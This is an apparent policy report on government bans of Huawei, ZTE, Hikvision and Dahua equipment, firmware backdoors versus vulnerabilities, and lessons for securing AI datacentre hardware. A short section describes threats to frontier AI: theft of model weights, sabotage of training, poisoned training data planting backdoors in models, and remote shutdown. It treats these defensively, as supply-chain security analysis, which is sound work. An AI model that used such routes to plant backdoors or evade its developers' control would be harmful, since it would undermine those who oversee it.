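# What telecom and camera vendor bans teach about securing AI hardware supply chains

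## Why networked equipment raises a question of trust

Vendor bans are government rules that keep equipment from particular companies out of telephone networks, public buildings or whole national markets. An inspector can test whether a toaster is safe, but a government that bans a vendor is mostly judging the maker and what it might do after the sale. An untrusted supplier here means a company that a government has formally judged too risky to supply some kind of equipment, whatever its legal label in that country.

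The telecom and camera bans mainly concern four Chinese companies. Huawei and ZTE, of Shenzhen, make equipment that runs phone and broadband networks. Hikvision and Dahua, of Hangzhou, make security cameras and their recorders. All four are on the Covered List, where the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), lists equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The July 2026 edition (FCC, 2026) dates the Huawei and ZTE entries to 12 March 2021. *Overview of the FCC Covered Equipment and Services List*, a guide by the testing company Nemko, lists Hikvision and Dahua for video surveillance.

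The bans came in three waves. From about 2012, governments began to keep Huawei and ZTE out of telecom networks, and some later paid carriers to remove installed equipment. Restrictions on Hikvision and Dahua cameras followed, at first mainly for government buildings and other sensitive sites. Then the United States moved from restricting companies to restricting whole product categories. It added foreign-produced drones to the Covered List in December 2025, consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and mobile robots in July 2026, according to the chronology in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

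### What the devices do, and who controls them after the sale

A base station is the radio equipment at a phone mast. It exchanges signals with nearby handsets and passes their traffic to the core, the central part of the network, which identifies subscribers and directs calls and data. Fixed networks have a similar structure. A UK government policy paper on the telecoms supply market explains that the line from a home to the local exchange corresponds to the radio link between handset and mast. A router forwards packets of data from one network to another. Home routers connect households to the internet, and much larger routers connect cities. A networked camera sends its pictures over the internet so that the owner can watch from elsewhere, receive alerts and sometimes keep recordings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *'Smart' security cameras* that, in rare cases,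 strangers can also watch.

All of these devices need software to work. A base station uses it to divide radio spectrum among many handsets from one millisecond to the next, a router to choose where each packet goes, and a camera to compress video and check passwords. This software is called firmware. It is built into the device and runs its hardware, and usually only the maker's updates replace it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes firmware as low-level control software in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off. NIST adds that many devices rarely or never receive a firmware update in their lifetime, and one definition in its glossary limits the term to programs that cannot be modified while they run.

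Makers of base stations, routers and cameras have to keep revising the firmware long after the sale, because phone standards change every few years and strangers on the internet constantly probe routers and cameras for flaws. An operator with thousands of masts cannot send an engineer to each one, so the updates travel over the network.

Remote updating is good security practice, but it also gives the maker lasting power over the device. Makers commonly sign each update with a secret cryptographic key, and the device rejects any update without that signature. This stops criminals from installing their own software, but it also stops the owner. The owner cannot easily read the software already on the device either, because makers generally ship firmware as machine code and keep the human-readable source code to themselves. An update can change almost anything the device does, so taking a router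 apart on delivery shows a buyer only what it was like before any later updates.

Refusing updates doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves known flaws open. After barring new models of foreign-produced routers from the market, the FCC in 2026 temporarily allowed software and firmware updates, including security patches, for models it had already authorised. The permission runs until at least 1 March 2027, according to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List to Include Foreign Manufactured Consumer Routers* (2026). Makers whose new products the US government had judged an unacceptable risk could therefore keep changing the software in their old ones, but a large number of unpatched routers would probably be more dangerous in the short run.

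An operator depends on a supplier more directly, from day to day, when it pays that supplier to run part of its network, an arrangement known as managed services. By July 2020 the NCSC (2020), the UK's lead technical authority on cyber security, had told British operators to have plans to leave Huawei's managed services immediately if necessary, because of the risks from US sanctions on Huawei.

### Vulnerability or backdoor

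A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a device do what its owner does not want, whether or not anyone intended the flaw. Most of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* similarly describe a weakness that a hostile party could exploit, regardless of how it got there. A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that someone put in a device on purpose, so calling a flaw a backdoor accuses someone of planting it.

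In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) try to make the distinction exact. They break every backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger that responds to a particular input, a payload that the trigger sets off, and the privileged state the intruder reaches, such as administrator control. They then compare four descriptions of the same device: the system its developers conceived, the system as it really behaves, the system its owner expects, and the system an analyst reconstructs by taking the software apart. Analysts find backdoors by building that last description.

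| What the analyst finds | In the developers' design? | In the actual device? | In the owner's expectations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary administrator access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Cannot tell | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No |

Outsiders normally cannot see what a device's developers intended. Suppose an analyst discovers that an overlong message gives its sender control of a router. The flaw is a vulnerability if a programmer forgot to check the length of messages and a backdoor if the programmer left the check out deliberately, but the code is the same in both cases. Thomas and Francillon conclude that nobody can tell a deniable backdoor from an accident on technical grounds alone. An investigator can look for clues in the record of who changed the code and when, or compare successive versions of the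 firmware and ask whether a change had any legitimate purpose. Thomas and Francillon concede that these methods rely on human judgement and do not prove intent.

Other discoveries look more clearly deliberate, and the dispute is about their purpose. If firmware contains a fixed password that opens every unit of a model, somebody wrote the code that accepts it, and Thomas and Francillon class such a password as intentional. But makers often describe these features as debugging tools left over from development, or as a way to change settings without bothering the user, and some of these explanations are surely true. Deliberate code is evidence that somebody wanted access, but it is far from enough to show that they wanted to spy.

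Whether a mechanism counts as a backdoor can also depend on the owner's agreement. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) defines a backdoor as a mechanism that meets all three tests of intent, consent and access. Under this definition, a maintenance login might be a backdoor if the device's owner has never heard of it, but an ordinary feature if the owner has agreed to it.

These distinctions make little immediate difference to the owner of an exposed device, because anyone who learns of the opening can use it. They matter a good deal to a government deciding whether to keep buying from the company, but the government often cannot determine from the code which case applies.

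### Four routes to a compromised device

The simplest route is for the maker to take part willingly. It designs the product, writes the firmware and holds the signing key, so it needs no one else's help and can act at any point in the product's life. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on automatic backdoor detection, warns that one backdoor in the firmware of routers or surveillance devices could compromise millions of them worldwide. But a maker that sells abroad has a commercial reason to refuse, because it risks losing its export business if anyone finds out.

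Legal compulsion weakens that argument. It is a government's power to order a company under its jurisdiction to help it, including in secret, and the company's own wishes may then count for little. The debate centres on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Tanner (2017) explains in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that Article 7 obliges any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and that Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to demand that help. Organisations and citizens must also keep secret what they learn of the work. According to the English translation of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017), the state undertakes to protect those who cooperate.

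The reach of these duties is less certain than the political debate sometimes implies. Neither article mentions altering exported equipment, so reading them to require it depends on the breadth of words like "support" and "assistance". The drafters also struck "enterprises" from the list of those who must help, although they kept "organizations". Tanner's main complaint is that the law is vague. It doesn't define "intelligence" or distinguish obstructing an agency, which is punishable, from merely failing to assist it. It gives nobody an explicit right to refuse and has no procedure for halting an improper demand, and a company with a grievance may be able to complain only to the agency concerned. American agencies also make secret demands of companies, but Tanner points out that companies have challenged those demands in US courts.

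The NCSC gave this law as one of its reasons for treating Huawei as a high-risk vendor, writing that Huawei could "be ordered to act in a way that is harmful to the UK". It based this judgement on the Chinese state's power to give such an order, not on any known order.

Interdiction means intercepting and altering equipment on its way from maker to buyer, without the maker's help. Tampering at a subcontractor works similarly. A single router may contain chips, circuit boards and software from many firms, and Thomas and Francillon note that some manufacturers have unknowingly shipped third-party software that added backdoors to otherwise clean products. In such cases, the brand is a poor guide to whether a device can be trusted, because the manufacturer is a victim too.

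Finally, an outsider can exploit an ordinary flaw without help from anyone in the supply chain. US officials listed foreign-produced routers in 2026 partly because of this danger. According to Morrison Foerster, they cited the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon attacks, hacking campaigns that the US government attributes to China. Poor engineering by the manufacturer increases this risk. In the NCSC's experience, Huawei's engineering quality was low and its processes opaque, which would be a concern even if the company's intentions were entirely friendly.

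A supplier ban deals directly with both makers that tamper with their equipment willingly and makers that are compelled to, and nobody has to decide which kind a company is. But it does this only for equipment that nobody has bought yet. When the FCC (2026) moved in June to prohibit the import and marketing of older equipment from suppliers already on its list, it let owners keep using what they had. A ban does very little against interdiction, since anyone who can open a crate from Huawei in transit can open one from a trusted maker. It helps against outsiders if the replacement is better built, which is not guaranteed. The eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon analysed were in products from American, Japanese and Taiwanese companies as well as Chinese ones.

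The product-wide bans also cover devices that an American company designs and a foreign factory assembles, so they reach some of the subcontractors that a list of company names misses. Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the change as a question of economic policy as well as security. The official case for the router ban supports this reading. Dori (2026), a telecommunications lawyer, quotes the FCC's warning of a "supply chain vulnerability" that could disrupt the economy and national defence, which seems to be a worry about depending on foreign factories, whatever firmware the routers run. The ban is a weaker response to the Typhoon campaigns, because moving a production line to another country does not correct a programming error.

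### What is at stake in frontier AI hardware

Developers train and run frontier AI models, the most capable ones, in datacentres full of accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's GPUs built for the calculations these models require. These datacentres also contain servers, network switches, optical links and power equipment from many suppliers, and much of it runs on firmware that its maker can update. In principle, an attacker could use all four routes, and what they gained would in some respects be more damaging than in a phone network.

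One target is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware without paying for the training or being bound by the developer's restrictions on use. This resembles eavesdropping on a telephone network, but an operator that removes a tap protects every later call, while a developer cannot get stolen weights back, and replacing the faulty equipment protects only the next model.

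Sabotage of training has no close parallel in telecoms. A training run can last for weeks or months, and equipment that introduced small errors could waste the money spent on the run or leave the developer with a poorer model. More precise interference might change how the finished model behaves. Researchers already know that poisoned training data can put backdoors in machine-learning models, which *ROSA* mentions as a separate type from backdoors in program code. Large clusters also suffer ordinary hardware faults, so a developer, like the analyst with the overlong message, might never learn whether the errors were accidental.

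The third danger is remote shutdown. Whoever can replace a device's firmware can usually also disable the device, and a datacentre stops working if enough of its network, cooling or power equipment is disabled. The US determination on power inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current, rests partly on a similar fear that foreign-produced units could compromise the country's electricity supply. Unlike theft or sabotage, a shutdown would be obvious within seconds, but an attacker trying to halt a rival's AI work during a crisis would not need to hide it.

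## Deciding which suppliers not to trust

A deliberate backdoor can look exactly like a programming mistake, so governments have mostly judged suppliers on things that are easier to see than intent. They have looked at who owns a company, which state can give it orders, how well it makes its products and, in the United States since late 2025, where it makes them. A company can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a Swedish manufacturer answers to Swedish courts but may assemble its base stations in China.

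### Ownership and legal compulsion

The US House Intelligence Committee reported in October 2012 on its investigation of Huawei and ZTE. *Huawei Technologies USA, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (Duncan, 2021) quotes the committee's finding that Huawei "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence". The committee told operators of government systems and their contractors to exclude Huawei's equipment, and it encouraged private companies to find other vendors. Its argument rested largely on Huawei's refusal to answer questions, especially about its relations with the Chinese government and Communist Party. A buyer may reasonably reject a supplier for refusing to answer questions, but the refusal is weak evidence of anything the supplier has done.

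In August 2018 the Australian government gave its carriers a more general test. It warned them that they might be failing to protect their networks if they used 5G vendors to whom a foreign government was likely to give extrajudicial directions that conflicted with Australian law. The guidance named no company or country, but Huawei announced that the government had barred both it and ZTE.

The word "extrajudicial" is important because Tanner found that the Chinese law has no procedure for halting an improper demand. Huawei says that it belongs to its employees, but a private company that cannot challenge a demand in court is little better placed to refuse than a state-owned one. A foreign subsidiary may not be much safer. The FCC rejected the argument that American subsidiaries of Chinese companies are immune from Chinese government control.

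The risk that China could compel a supplier to act against its customers would justify excluding almost any supplier in China, because Chinese law applies to all of them. A government therefore also has to judge how much harm a particular product could do. Australian officials argued that 5G would move sensitive functions out of the network's core and closer to the masts, so keeping a distrusted vendor out of the core would no longer contain the risk.

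Governments have also acted against the camera makers on human rights grounds, which have little to do with espionage. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hikvision and Dahua on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, because it found them implicated in the repression and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The European Parliament gave similar reasons in 2021 when it voted to remove Hikvision's thermal cameras from its buildings.

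This objection would apply even to a perfectly secure camera. The Covered List is only for equipment that endangers the United States or its people, so American officials have had to defend the camera ban on security grounds instead. Still, a company that supplies surveillance systems to the police in Xinjiang has working ties with the Chinese security services, which makes it somewhat easier to imagine the two cooperating abroad.

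### The quality of the product

European governments have been more willing to weigh a supplier's engineering alongside its legal position. Under the EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020, each member state assesses its suppliers and restricts the high-risk ones, excluding them where necessary from the most sensitive parts of the network. In a joint risk assessment in October 2019, the member states had agreed to consider the chance that a non-EU government would interfere with the supplier, the supplier's ability to keep delivering, and the overall quality of its products and security practices. The toolbox was not binding and did not list any companies, so one member state could treat a supplier as high-risk while its neighbour accepted it.

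Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 contains a longer list of factors. It lets a minister designate a vendor if national security makes it necessary. The minister may consider the quality and security of the vendor's goods, the reliability of its supply, who owns or controls it, which countries it is connected with, and how easily someone could influence it to act against British interests. The Act sets no weights or thresholds for these factors, so a vendor can't tell from it how much of any one would lead to designation.

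Quality is the only ground for distrust that a supplier can do much about. Huawei cannot change Chinese law, but it can hire better engineers, and outsiders can check whether its products improve. Quality is therefore a poor basis for a permanent ban. A government relying on it alone would have to readmit Huawei once its engineering was good enough, and exclude any friendly company whose engineering was as bad as Huawei's had been. The faults British inspectors found in Huawei's software counted against the company, but a clean inspection would not have shown whether Beijing might one day order a malicious update.

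### Who decides in the United States

The FCC keeps the Covered List but does not decide what belongs on it. Under the Secure Networks Act of 2020, it acts on a determination from one of four sources, which Judge Pan (2024) sets out in *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. They are an interagency body with national security expertise, the Commerce Department acting under a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains, a national security agency, and Congress, which named Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and the radio maker Hytera in the 2019 defence law. The equipment must also be able to do certain things, such as route users' traffic or let someone disrupt a network remotely, or otherwise pose an unacceptable risk.

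Once a qualifying determination arrives, the FCC has to list the equipment, which stops new models from getting the authorisation they need for sale. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* points out that the agency has no authority to make such a finding itself. The FCC also does not reopen the findings it receives. An interagency body convened by the White House completed its determination on drones on 21 December 2025, and the FCC listed them the next day. The determination on routers arrived on a Friday in March 2026 and took effect the following Monday.

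Huawei had received a slower and more open procedure. In 2019 the FCC barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies it designated as national security threats. It published an initial designation of Huawei, invited comments, and made the designation final about seven months later. Huawei lost, but it had a formal chance to answer the unclassified case against it, and router makers had no comparable chance in 2026. It is also unclear who belonged to the body that judged their products, which the law firm Wiley calls "unnamed" in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

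Security agencies hold secret intelligence that a telecoms regulator does not, which is a good reason to leave the judgement to them. But then nobody outside the agencies tests the evidence before a listing takes effect.

### What the courts were willing to review

Huawei challenged the subsidy rule in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing among other things that the FCC had no authority over national security. Judge Duncan wrote that this claim "gives us pause" and that the court would have set the rule aside if it had thought the FCC was acting as a kind of State Department. The court upheld the rule in June 2021 because Congress had given the FCC broad authority over communications and because expert agencies contributed to the FCC's judgements about security.

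The judges reviewed whether the FCC had considered the important arguments and explained itself reasonably, not whether Huawei was dangerous. Some of the FCC's explanations only just passed. It had estimated that the rule would cost at most $960 million, and it reasoned that preventing a disruption of 0.005 per cent to the US economy would be worth more than that. Huawei objected that the agency had no hard evidence that the rule would deliver its benefits. Duncan agreed, but he found the analysis reasonable anyway. The court also dismissed Huawei's complaints about its own initial designation as premature, according to Justia's summary of *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021).

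Hikvision and Dahua did a little better in the D.C. Circuit in April 2024. They argued that their cameras were not "communications equipment" and had never belonged on the Covered List. Judge Pan did not decide whether they were right, because she concluded that Congress had ratified the list as it stood in November 2021, so any earlier mistake by the FCC no longer mattered. Congress had passed the Secure Equipment Act that month, ordering the FCC to stop authorising anything on the list, and it plainly knew that both companies were on it.

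Hikvision and Dahua won on the scope of the ban. It covers their cameras only for certain purposes, including the surveillance of critical infrastructure, and the FCC had stretched "critical infrastructure" to mean anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions. The companies said that this could include coffee shops, used car lots and dry cleaners, and the FCC did not rebut them. At the hearing, its lawyer could not identify any infrastructure that would fall outside the definition. The court struck down the definition and told the agency to revise it.

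Because Pan relied on what Congress did in 2021, her reasoning does not protect entries the FCC added later. The Chinese drone maker DJI went to the Ninth Circuit in February 2026 without waiting for the FCC to reconsider its listing (Dreid, 2026, *DJI Asks 9th Circ. To Strike Down FCC 'Covered List' Ruling*). In a second case, still pending in June 2026, Hikvision argues that Congress never let the FCC pull already authorised equipment from the market (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*).

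Procedure may delay an answer on the newer listings. The telecoms lawyers Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tip of the Spear* that an FCC bureau, not the commissioners, announces additions to the list. The FCC has argued in court that a company must ask the commissioners to review the bureau's decision before it can sue, and its rules generally exclude from that review any arguments the bureau had no chance to consider. A company could therefore spend months in agency review while the ban on its new models stays in force.

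### From named companies to whole product types

Until December 2025, entries on the Covered List identified particular companies. The four product types added since then are covered if they are produced in any foreign country, whatever the producer's nationality.

| Product | Date listed | Dangers that officials gave | Main exemptions by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical parts | 22 December 2025 | Surveillance, data theft, remote disabling, attacks on crowds, reliance on foreign factories | Models on a Pentagon-cleared list, products with enough American content, toys, approved products |
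| Consumer routers | 23 March 2026 | Hacking of homes and infrastructure, reliance on foreign factories | Approved products |
| Power inverters | 28 July 2026 | Remote shutdown, data theft, reliance on foreign factories | Products with enough American content or eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit, approved products |
| Mobile robots | 28 July 2026 | Spying, remote hijacking, reliance on foreign factories | Approved products |

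The drone determination attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) relied partly on legal compulsion. Officials wrote that "certain legal regimes in foreign countries" can force companies to hand over live images and locations, or to change a drone's behaviour through an update. They also cited US government guidance on Chinese-made drones. But they listed drones from all foreign countries, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that neither the FCC's notice nor the determination mentions foreign adversaries when describing the risk. Chinese law is a poor reason to exclude a Norwegian drone, and in March 2026 officials approved one, the Scout 137 inspection drone, until the end of the year.

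The argument about dependence does cover every country. The drone determination said that American companies could not meet wartime demand while relying on foreign parts. The router assessment began from the President's national security strategy, under which the country should never depend on outsiders for core components. Country of production makes sense as a test of dependence, because a blockade, an export ban or a war can cut off a factory abroad no matter how honest its owner is, and checking the firmware does nothing to prevent that.

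Country of production is a much weaker guide to hacking risk. When the FCC (2026) listed routers, it published a determination that cited the Typhoon campaigns and a long series of password attacks that Microsoft had traced to compromised foreign-made routers. But nearly all consumer routers are made abroad, so nearly all hacked ones would be too, even if origin made no difference. To show that origin matters, officials would need to compare foreign and American routers of similar age and design, and the determination contains no such comparison. The FCC's listing also leaves out routers made only for businesses, although Davis Wright Tremaine notes that attackers targeted some of those too.

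The inverter and robot determinations are more directly about remote control. The FCC (2026) quotes officials who fear that foreign firms could switch off inverters or use them to collect data, and that someone could take over a robot remotely. These dangers depend on who controls a device's connection and software. A foreign factory is at best a rough sign of who that is, because an American company may write the firmware for a device assembled in Vietnam, and a Chinese company may write it for one assembled in Texas.

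### Industrial policy and evasion

Critics say that such rules protect American factories as much as American networks, and the approval process gives them good evidence. A company that wants an exemption for a foreign-made router has to explain why it doesn't already make the router in the United States, submit a timed plan for making it there, describe the investment it will make over the next one to five years, and report progress every quarter. Approval lasts at most 18 months. Officials do ask about ownership, the origin of components and firmware, and responsibility for updates, but their standard list of requirements includes no security test. Crowell & Moring's *Firewall Up* (2026) observed that it was unclear whether the FCC would audit the routers' security, even though attackers usually get in through firmware flaws and weak passwords.

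The rules on inverters strengthen the criticism. In August 2026 the FCC (2026) removed foreign-produced inverters that qualify for a federal manufacturing tax credit, after the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) found that they posed no unacceptable risk. The department reasoned that Congress had offered the credit for domestic production, so these inverters should count as domestic. An inverter can also qualify as domestic if it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent for deliveries from 2029. An American-made inverter with 70 per cent American parts would therefore be acceptable if delivered in December 2028 but treated as a national security risk if delivered a month later, unless it qualified for an exemption.

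Not every exemption is of this kind. The tax credit excludes products made with material help from "prohibited foreign entities", which at least bears on who is behind the supplier. The August revision also dropped inverters that do not feed power into the public grid, because a failure there would have only local effects. Drones on the Pentagon's cleared list were exempted after "rigorous security testing", according to Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination*. Yet that exemption also expires, originally at the start of 2027 and now a year later. Officials set a time limit because they want an independent American drone industry, even though the tested drones will be no easier to hack after that date.

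CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, estimates that the 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years and wants the FCC to concentrate on identifiable threats. Its members would bear some of that cost, so the figure deserves caution. Its Disruptive Competition Project argues that equipment made in a close ally does not raise the same security concerns as equipment from elsewhere.

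Supporters reply that a list of companies is too easy to evade. A banned maker can sell its products under another company's brand, supply parts for someone else's device, or set up new affiliates faster than officials can identify them. The FCC has investigated alleged sales of rebranded equipment, Goel and colleagues report, and in 2025 it had to clarify what "produced by" a listed company means. Under a rule covering all foreign production, officials don't have to trace these links, and a Chinese drone maker gains nothing by moving assembly to Malaysia under a new name.

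Huawei made part of this argument to the FCC. It said that a ban on named companies would ignore the risks from other big suppliers that manufacture in China or buy parts there, and that the agency should restrict dangerous equipment regardless of who made it. The FCC answered that Huawei and ZTE posed a "unique" threat, which Duncan called off-point, though he did not think the flaw was fatal. The agency also said that exempting some of a distrusted company's products would let bad actors evade the ban through "clever engineering". Duncan thought the agency had the stronger argument on that point, "if just barely".

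But rules based on place of production have gaps too. According to Crowell & Moring, a router produced in the United States does not fall under the March 2026 entry merely because it contains foreign parts. The inverter definition does not mention ownership, so a Chinese-owned factory in the United States could build inverters that count as domestic if it used enough American components. To block them, officials would have to name the company, the method that the product listings were supposed to improve on.

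The strongest supporters of the new listings defend them mainly as measures against China. *FCC Confronts Chinese-Produced Power Inverters and Robots* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, welcomes the July entries as a way to push China out of American infrastructure. If that is the aim, a rule could cover everything made in China and all products of companies under Chinese jurisdiction or control, wherever they are made. The rule would still apply if those companies moved production abroad, and it would exempt most allied producers. Officials would still have to trace ownership, which is slow and sometimes impossible, and the United States would remain dependent on allied factories.

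The Commerce Department was preparing to use its existing powers aimed at foreign adversaries on drones and small routers before the White House turned to the FCC, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026). The department was also working on rules for networking equipment in datacentres, but the FCC may restrict such equipment first. Goel and colleagues cite a Reuters report that officials are considering adding optical transceivers to the FCC's Covered List. These plug-in modules turn electrical signals into light to link a datacentre's machines.

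## What the public evidence of backdoors shows

Governments could restrict suppliers without publishing proof that any of them had planted a backdoor, though such proof may exist in secret. The public evidence consists of about a dozen cases, put forward by hobbyists, security companies, journalists and officials, and its quality varies widely. For each case, it matters what was found, who confirmed it, whether anyone showed that it was deliberate, and whether anyone used it. The camera flaws are well confirmed, but there is little sign that they were intentional. Reports of spying through Huawei equipment describe deliberate attacks, but outsiders can verify very little of what they allege.

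### Cameras

In March 2017, Montecrypto, a member of the online camera forum IPcamtalk, told Hikvision that a stranger could take administrator control of many of its cameras. Hikvision confirmed the flaw the next day. Its public notice, *Privilege-Escalation Vulnerability* (2017), said the problem could arise "under certain, fairly uncommon circumstances". *Hikvision Cameras*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and warned that an attacker would need little skill to exploit it.

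Montecrypto also gave Hikvision a deadline to "explain why the backdoor is there", according to the security company Bitdefender. Hikvision answered that a developer had left debugging code in by mistake. Montecrypto called this plausible in his public write-up, *Access control bypass in Hikvision IP Cameras*. Nobody had tried to hide the code, and cameras for the Chinese market contained it too, which would be odd if the aim were to spy only on foreigners.

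The timing looks worse for Hikvision. Montecrypto noticed that the code had begun to disappear from new firmware in January and February 2017, after the company's leaders had publicly denied that any such backdoor existed. The version numbers in CISA's advisory support his account. If the build numbers are dates, as they appear to be, the oldest affected firmware is from March 2014 and the earliest corrected version is from 23 January 2017, six weeks before he reported the flaw. Someone at Hikvision therefore probably knew about the code before he did. But a company would act in much the same way whether it was quietly fixing an embarrassing mistake or removing a deliberate backdoor. Hikvision has always denied deliberately putting backdoors in its products, including in a statement that SEN.news reported.

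In May 2017, CISA knew of no public tools for exploiting the Hikvision flaw. The security company Fortinet reported attempts to exploit it in January 2025, as did the SANS Internet Storm Center that September. In March 2026, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Adds Hikvision Vulnerability KEV Catalog -3-5-26* (2026). Hikvision had issued a fix nine years earlier. Some owners could not install it, because cameras from unauthorised dealers often ran altered firmware, and an official update might have switched the menus to Chinese.

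Dahua had a similar scandal in the same month. SecurityWeek's *Backdoor Found in Dahua Video Recorders, Cameras* reported that a researcher known as bashis had found a way past the login of its cameras and recorders and called it a backdoor. bashis (2017) wrote to a security mailing list that more than a million vulnerable devices were online, some sold under other companies' brands, and that independent researchers had verified the finding. Dahua released new firmware. It first named 11 affected models and then found more, according to CISA's *Dahua Technology Co., Ltd Digital Video Recorders and IP Cameras*, which also warned that exploits were already public. Calling the vulnerability a backdoor was bashis's own judgement. Dahua's updates confirm that it existed but do not show how it got there.

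By contrast, the researcher who found the next big Hikvision flaw, known as Watchful IP, thought it was not deliberate. He reported it privately in June 2021, and Hikvision published a fix in September. Hikvision's own Canadian site quotes his answer to whether it was a Chinese government backdoor: "No, definitely NOT. You wouldn't do it like this." When a journalist pressed him, he replied in *Request for Comment response (CVE-2021-36260)* (Watchful IP, 2021) that he had almost 30 years' experience in IT, that a deliberate implant would look totally different, and that Hikvision had not influenced his wording. He declined to give his technical reasons, so readers have to trust his expertise. His argument is good evidence against a crude backdoor, but weaker evidence against one disguised as a mistake.

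Attackers can exploit a flaw whether or not it was put there deliberately. In late September 2021, CISA's alert *RCE Vulnerability in Hikvision Cameras (CVE-2021-36260)* urged owners to install the fix. By December, criminals were using the flaw to add cameras to Moobot, a network of hijacked devices, according to Fortinet findings that Security Affairs reported.

The most serious known use of these flaws came during the war in the Middle East in 2026. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) describes a surge of attempts to hack Hikvision and Dahua cameras from 28 February, in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus. The attempts came from servers that Check Point, an Israeli security company, attributes to Iranian hackers. The servers scanned for both Hikvision flaws and a Dahua flaw from 2021. Check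 Point infers, mainly from the timing, that Iran wanted to see where its missiles had landed and perhaps to choose targets. There was a precedent in June 2025, when Iran reportedly took control of a street camera facing Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science just before a missile hit the institute. The UAE's cyber security council warned in *Exploited Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in Hikvision IP Cameras* (2026) that attackers were exploiting the 2017 flaw.

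In October of that year, Ukraine's computer emergency team said that intruders had changed the settings of Dahua cameras and recorders and created new user accounts (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras*). They appeared to reach the devices through Dahua's remote-viewing cloud service, which can connect to a camera behind a firewall, and then to use weak passwords or the 2021 flaws. The team did not identify the intruders. In August, the security company Hunt.io had counted more than 14,500 compromised Dahua devices, with the confirmed infections concentrated in Ukraine and Russia. Ukrainian government bodies and military units nevertheless kept buying Dahua equipment in 2026.

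None of these reports accuses the makers, or the Chinese government, of carrying out the attacks. They do show that a camera can endanger a country at war even if its maker meant no harm. A ban on Hikvision and Dahua in sensitive places would have removed the cameras Iran was looking for, but in most cases a firmware update would have protected them, because fixes were available for every flaw on Check Point's list. The Iranian servers did not try other brands, perhaps because the two Chinese brands are easier to break into, or just because they are so common.

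### Telecom networks

Vodafone's dispute with Huawei is the best-documented of the telecom cases. Bloomberg reported on it in April 2019, drawing on Vodafone's internal security documents from 2009 and 2011 and on people involved. Vodafone Italy had been buying home routers from Huawei since 2008, and by October 2009 its managers had a list of 26 open bugs in them, six of which they called critical. They were particularly worried about telnet, an old protocol for controlling a device remotely, and asked Huawei to remove or disable it.

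An outside contractor tested the routers again in early 2011 and named the telnet service as the greatest concern. Huawei promised to remove it and later said it had, but Vodafone found that the service could still be started. Huawei then refused to remove it completely. It said it needed telnet to configure and test the routers during manufacturing, and offered to switch it off afterwards. Vodafone's chief information security officer, Bryan Littlefair, complained of Huawei "agreeing to remove the code, then trying to hide it".

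Vodafone and Huawei confirmed the flaws but rejected Bloomberg's interpretation of them. They said that Huawei had fixed the problems in 2011 and 2012, according to Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*, and that Vodafone had no evidence of unauthorised access. Huawei described the service as a maintenance and diagnostic function common across the industry. Vodafone said that the service could not be reached from the internet and that Bloomberg was wrong to say it could have let Huawei into the Italian fixed network, Fierce Network reported. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the flaws persisted after 2012 and were also present in Britain, Germany, Spain and Portugal.

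Vodafone had a commercial interest in defending Huawei. Huawei was its fourth-largest supplier, about a third of its British radio network used Huawei equipment, and its chief executive was lobbying against bans. But Vodafone also had a strong reason to look for a real intrusion.

By Zdziarski's definition, the telnet service seems to have become a backdoor when Vodafone told Huawei to remove it, because Vodafone no longer consented to the access. That doesn't make it a tool for espionage. Stefano Zanero, a computer security professor at the Politecnico di Milano, told Bloomberg that the flaws had "all the characteristics of backdoors", including deniability and a tendency to reappear in later versions. He also said that most backdoors are designed to look like mistakes, so the code alone could not show what Huawei intended. The more useful lesson for a buyer is that Huawei said it had removed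 the service when it had not, and Vodafone found out only by testing again.

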